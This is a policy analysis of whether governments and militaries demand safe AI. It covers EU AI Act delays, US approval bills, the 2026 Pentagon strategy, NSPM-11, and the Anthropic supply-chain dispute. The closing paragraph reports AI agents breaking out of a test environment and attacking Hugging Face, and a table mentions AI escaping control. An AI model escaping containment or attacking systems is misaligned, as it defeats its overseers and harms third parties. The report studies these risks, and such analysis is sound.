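| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as lifts or toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission's main reason for the change was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready and some member states hadn't appointed regulators. It also presented the change as part of an effort to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. American officials and large European companies had been asking for a delay, but there is no way to tell how much they influenced the decision. Competition therefore probably weakened European safety rules somewhat, but the rules for frontier models stayed in place.

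Brookings notes that the EU spoke of €20 billion for its own AI "gigafactories" in early 2025, offered half that in public money in July 2026, and now hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Member states argue about who will host the computers, whose companies will benefit, who will pay and where the jobs will go, rather than about safety. They may be able to leave safety out because the AI Act already covers any frontier model trained there and sold in Europe.

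### Approval before release in the United States

Some members of Congress want to make safety a condition for AI companies in the United States. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would let it limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three had become law by early December, and only one Republican had backed the SAFE AI Act.

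The order to Anthropic in June shows that the US government can already stop a release when it wants to, but it has no duty to look at the safety evidence first. An approval law would create that duty and give other governments something to ask for before they bought or hosted an American model. The law would not commit the US government to anything if it decided to build a frontier system of its own.

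### Conditions compared

Public statements are an imperfect guide to what governments demand. Agreements to host data centres or share computing power are often confidential, as are many arrangements for testing models before release. The Pax Silica letter became public only because Reuters obtained a draft. A government might have privately insisted on a safety review to avoid embarrassing an ally or alarming its own voters, or privately dropped a safety demand it had made in public. The motives in the table are inferred from what each government said, paid for and enforced.

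| Country | Form of participation | Stated condition | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Backs its companies, runs the Genesis Mission and leads Pax Silica | Stay ahead of China, with no global governance | Dominance |
| China | Supports its companies and leads its own international organisation | AI stays under human control, and American firms don't set the rules | Catching up, independence and domestic control |
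| European Union | Funds computing centres and joined Pax Silica | Developers selling frontier models must manage serious risks | Sovereignty, jobs and consumer protection |
| Japan | Backs Noetra and joined Pax Silica | No safety condition for joining made public | Industrial strength and secure supplies |
| South Korea | Funds national models and joined Pax Silica | Entrants must develop their models independently | Independence and national standing |
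| Canada | Funds computing power and a safety institute | None made public, though advisers propose common safety standards | Economic benefit and access, with some concern about safety |

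## Whether armed forces demand safe AI before they use it

Armed forces might seem the part of a government most likely to insist on safe AI, because soldiers can die if a weapon fails or does something they didn't order, while a tax office can live with software that is sometimes wrong. If commanders refused to rely on AI until tests showed that it worked and did only what they ordered, they could make safety a condition for joining frontier AI development, even for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead.

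### Why commanders might insist

Armed forces have their own reasons to look for serious safety flaws in AI, because a system with such flaws doesn't work well. Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, makes this argument about nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writing that "militaries want their systems to work". Horowitz adds that modern forces already test their equipment strictly. In the American military, the fear that nobody can fully check AI is a key obstacle to using it in critical systems.

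Commanders also like to keep control of their weapons. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of American bombers, explained why a new nuclear-capable bomber would carry a crew: "I like the man in the loop." A Soviet false alarm in 1983 shows the value of having a person involved. An early-warning system reported an incoming American attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a malfunction. That system didn't use machine learning. Developers of an AI version would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones, and an officer used to trusting it might not overrule it.

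Other analysts expect countries to put rivalry ahead of caution. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2019 that countries afraid of falling behind would rush AI into use before testing it properly.

Both arguments can be right, because a commander compares a new system with the equipment the force already has. Suppose the old equipment succeeds in 60% of missions, and a new AI system succeeds in 75% untested or 95% after six months of testing and repairs. A force at peace would wait, while a force that expected war next month would use the untested system. Fear of a rival can therefore shorten testing even when commanders care only about reliability. The 75% success rate also doesn't measure the risk of many failures at once. Thousands of copies of one model could all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human crews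 mostly fail one at a time.

Horowitz expects some nuclear powers to be less careful than others. A state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack might automate more of its response, while one that is sure it could strike back has little reason to take risks with AI. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years, and Horowitz concedes that this is a large caveat. People also tend to overrate a new technology at first and stop looking for its errors, so a force can want a system that works and wrongly believe it has one. Political leaders who expect very fast wars may also push AI on officers who don't yet trust it.

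### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, shows pressure from political leaders. In the six-page memo, dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior commanders that he expected a long race in military AI, in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

That line comes from a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", about how quickly the department adopts new tools. Hegseth didn't define "alignment". He probably meant it in the technical sense used earlier, but in a large bureaucracy it could also mean agreement between offices. In either case, he instructed the department to accept more risk in return for speed.

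The strategy affects testing in several ways:

- Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to hiring and data sharing.
- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- The department wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.
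- Officials must report each month on how fast the leading projects deploy AI. Figures for use and "mission impact" will largely decide which systems get more money.

The strategy doesn't abolish testing, but it sets no new minimum for it. Officials don't have to count accidents or failures, although "mission impact" might reflect some of them. The department's actual cuts to testing depend on what the board waives.

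Some of this haste is defensible. Hegseth wrote that models were becoming more robust every day, and if that is true, a soldier using last year's model may be worse off than one using a new model that has been only briefly checked. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes in war, so delaying a useful system can lead to deaths.

### Four requirements in June

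On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's policy on AI in national security. It tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that everything they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

| Requirement | Definition | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
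| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | A system that searches satellite images misses a missile launcher in clear weather |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | It finds launchers in the desert but not in snow |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | It learns to report whatever its users want to see |
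| Controllable | People can monitor it and correct it | It keeps raising false alarms and nobody can stop it |

The memorandum's four requirements are the best evidence that armed forces demand safety, and they go well beyond reliability. "Steerable" is close to what researchers mean by aligned, and a system that nobody could control would fail the fourth requirement. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritise research on all four, which could help civilian developers.

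The policy makes agencies responsible for the four qualities, but it mentions contract clauses in connection with a different rule, which says that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the policy makes assurance a term of the contract (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). That goes slightly further than the text, though agencies will probably write the four requirements into contracts too. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

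The government checks the systems itself. The Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. White House officials would review these methods, which may stay classified. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. Testers inside the Pentagon can see secret uses of AI that outsiders can't, but they work for the people who want the systems quickly. Penney had a similar conflict of interest when he investigated a fire at the plant that supplied his own weapons laboratory.

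### Do the two policies conflict?

The strategy and the memorandum are more alike than their language suggests. Both require the newest models without delay, and neither contains an instruction to skip legally required tests. Nguyen believes the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, rather than trading one for the other. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

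An official can meet both the four requirements and the 30-day deadline only if testing is fast enough. Two weeks of testing would fit, but if testing takes three months, the official has to miss the deadline or cut the testing short. The monthly reports that Hegseth ordered will show a missed deadline but not shortened testing. Officials will face this choice often, because developers keep replacing their models and each new one needs testing.

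The president's memorandum takes precedence over Hegseth's strategy, and agencies have to make their own rules consistent with it. But the memorandum isn't a statute, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't set by statute. Although the board presumably can't overrule the president, it might still waive the detailed testing rules that officials write to carry out the memorandum.

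### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

The policies do agree about suppliers. In the January strategy, Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract within 180 days, so that no company could restrict how the armed forces used its model. Anthropic was already resisting such terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon knew this in July 2025, when it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

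That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause development in February, so it was willing to lose a major customer over its two remaining restrictions but not to keep a safety commitment that slowed it down against its rivals.

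Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Horowitz expects commanders to make this reliability argument, but here the supplier made it to the armed forces. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written with AI's abilities in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

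Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold a veto over the department. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute as being about who decides which uses are safe. The Pentagon could therefore reject Anthropic's limits without rejecting safety. It has its own directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing and approval by senior officials. The June memorandum ordered an update to that directive. AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, argues that a company can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

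The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would interfere with its use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the episode had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable Claude. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

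The Pentagon could therefore present a supplier's safety limit as a reliability problem. A commander can't depend on a system if its maker might withdraw it during an operation, even for a good reason. The same desire for reliability can lead armed forces to demand better testing and to remove safety limits set by others.

The risk of sabotage was smaller than Michael suggested. Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the two limits existed only in writing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. But NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told the court AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't assess one as it would a piece of hardware. If so, the same applies to every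 company's models, and the four requirements of the June memorandum are very hard to check.

The armed forces, meanwhile, kept using Claude. In March, the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that they had relied on it heavily to choose targets in Iran. Replacing a system during a war takes time, but commanders who thought Claude might fail on purpose would probably have tried harder to do without it.

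### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whom it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use |
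| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Decision | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had broken the law and violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Lin didn't believe that officials really saw the company as a saboteur. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic so broadly.

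The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the Pentagon on national security. Its majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. By that definition, a company's motives don't matter. Anthropic also shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

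Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings differ more on the facts than on the law. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law's narrower definition. But Lin found that officials were retaliating against a critic, while the appeals court found an ordinary contract dispute.

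The designation under the 2018 law still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin's ruling blocks Hegseth's order to contractors and the ban across the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that its decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that they would agree to rehear it.

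### When a safety limit keeps a supplier out

The entry rules described so far required a company or country to accept a safety standard, but this supplier lost its place because it insisted on a safety limit. The June memorandum may make such exclusions general practice, since it requires agencies to drop companies that repeatedly violate its policies.

Anthropic's stand also shows how little one supplier can achieve alone. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its place. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though as a rival he is not a neutral judge. The two uses would be off limits to the armed forces only if every capable supplier refused to support them or Congress banned them. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, so that neither a company nor the executive branch has the final say on what is lawful.

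Opinion within the military and the industry is divided. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Retired officers can speak more freely than serving ones, so their brief may reflect doubts inside the forces, but it doesn't show how common those doubts are.

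### Other armed forces

China publishes very little about how its armed forces test AI, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese commanders are more patient than Hegseth. Britain is more open. Its defence ministry's November 2024 directive on "dependable" AI requires project teams to manage a system's risks throughout its working life.

The clearest public promises concern nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that China, France, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using them. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control these weapons. This fits the reliability argument, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The promise is also easy to make, because leaders give up nothing they wanted. It doesn't commit anyone to a particular test, and no inspector can check it.

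Sixty countries have also endorsed a declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States initiated, but China has not. In the June memorandum, the White House asserted that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gave no evidence. If American officials believe this, they have a reason to hurry whether or not it is true. Chinese officers who read Hegseth's strategy could easily conclude the same about the United States.

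### Safe for whom?

An armed force can insist on reliable AI and still resist measures that would make AI safer for everyone else. Soviet biological weapons developers wanted anthrax that killed reliably, but that reliability did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk when anthrax leaked from a military facility there in 1979.

| Danger | Does a force have its own reason to prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A weapon breaks down or attacks its own side | Yes |
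| A system ignores orders | Yes |
| A supplier withdraws or changes a system | Yes, which can mean removing the supplier's safety limits |
| A system obeys an order that violates people's rights | Mainly if the law, its leaders or the public insist |
| Faster weapons make a rival panic in a crisis | Partly, but it also wants to be faster than the rival |
| Advanced AI escapes everyone's control | Yes, but it may fear a rival's AI more |

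The four requirements in the June memorandum mostly address the first two rows. A system could meet all four and still be very good at mass surveillance. The memorandum separately forbids unlawful surveillance and requires respect for civil liberties, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the language on rights as "lip service".

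Military demand for safe AI could help most with preventing loss of control, because commanders want obedient systems as much as safety researchers do. But armed forces mostly test commercial models after developers have finished them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment, and a more capable model could do far more damage before any military tester had seen it.
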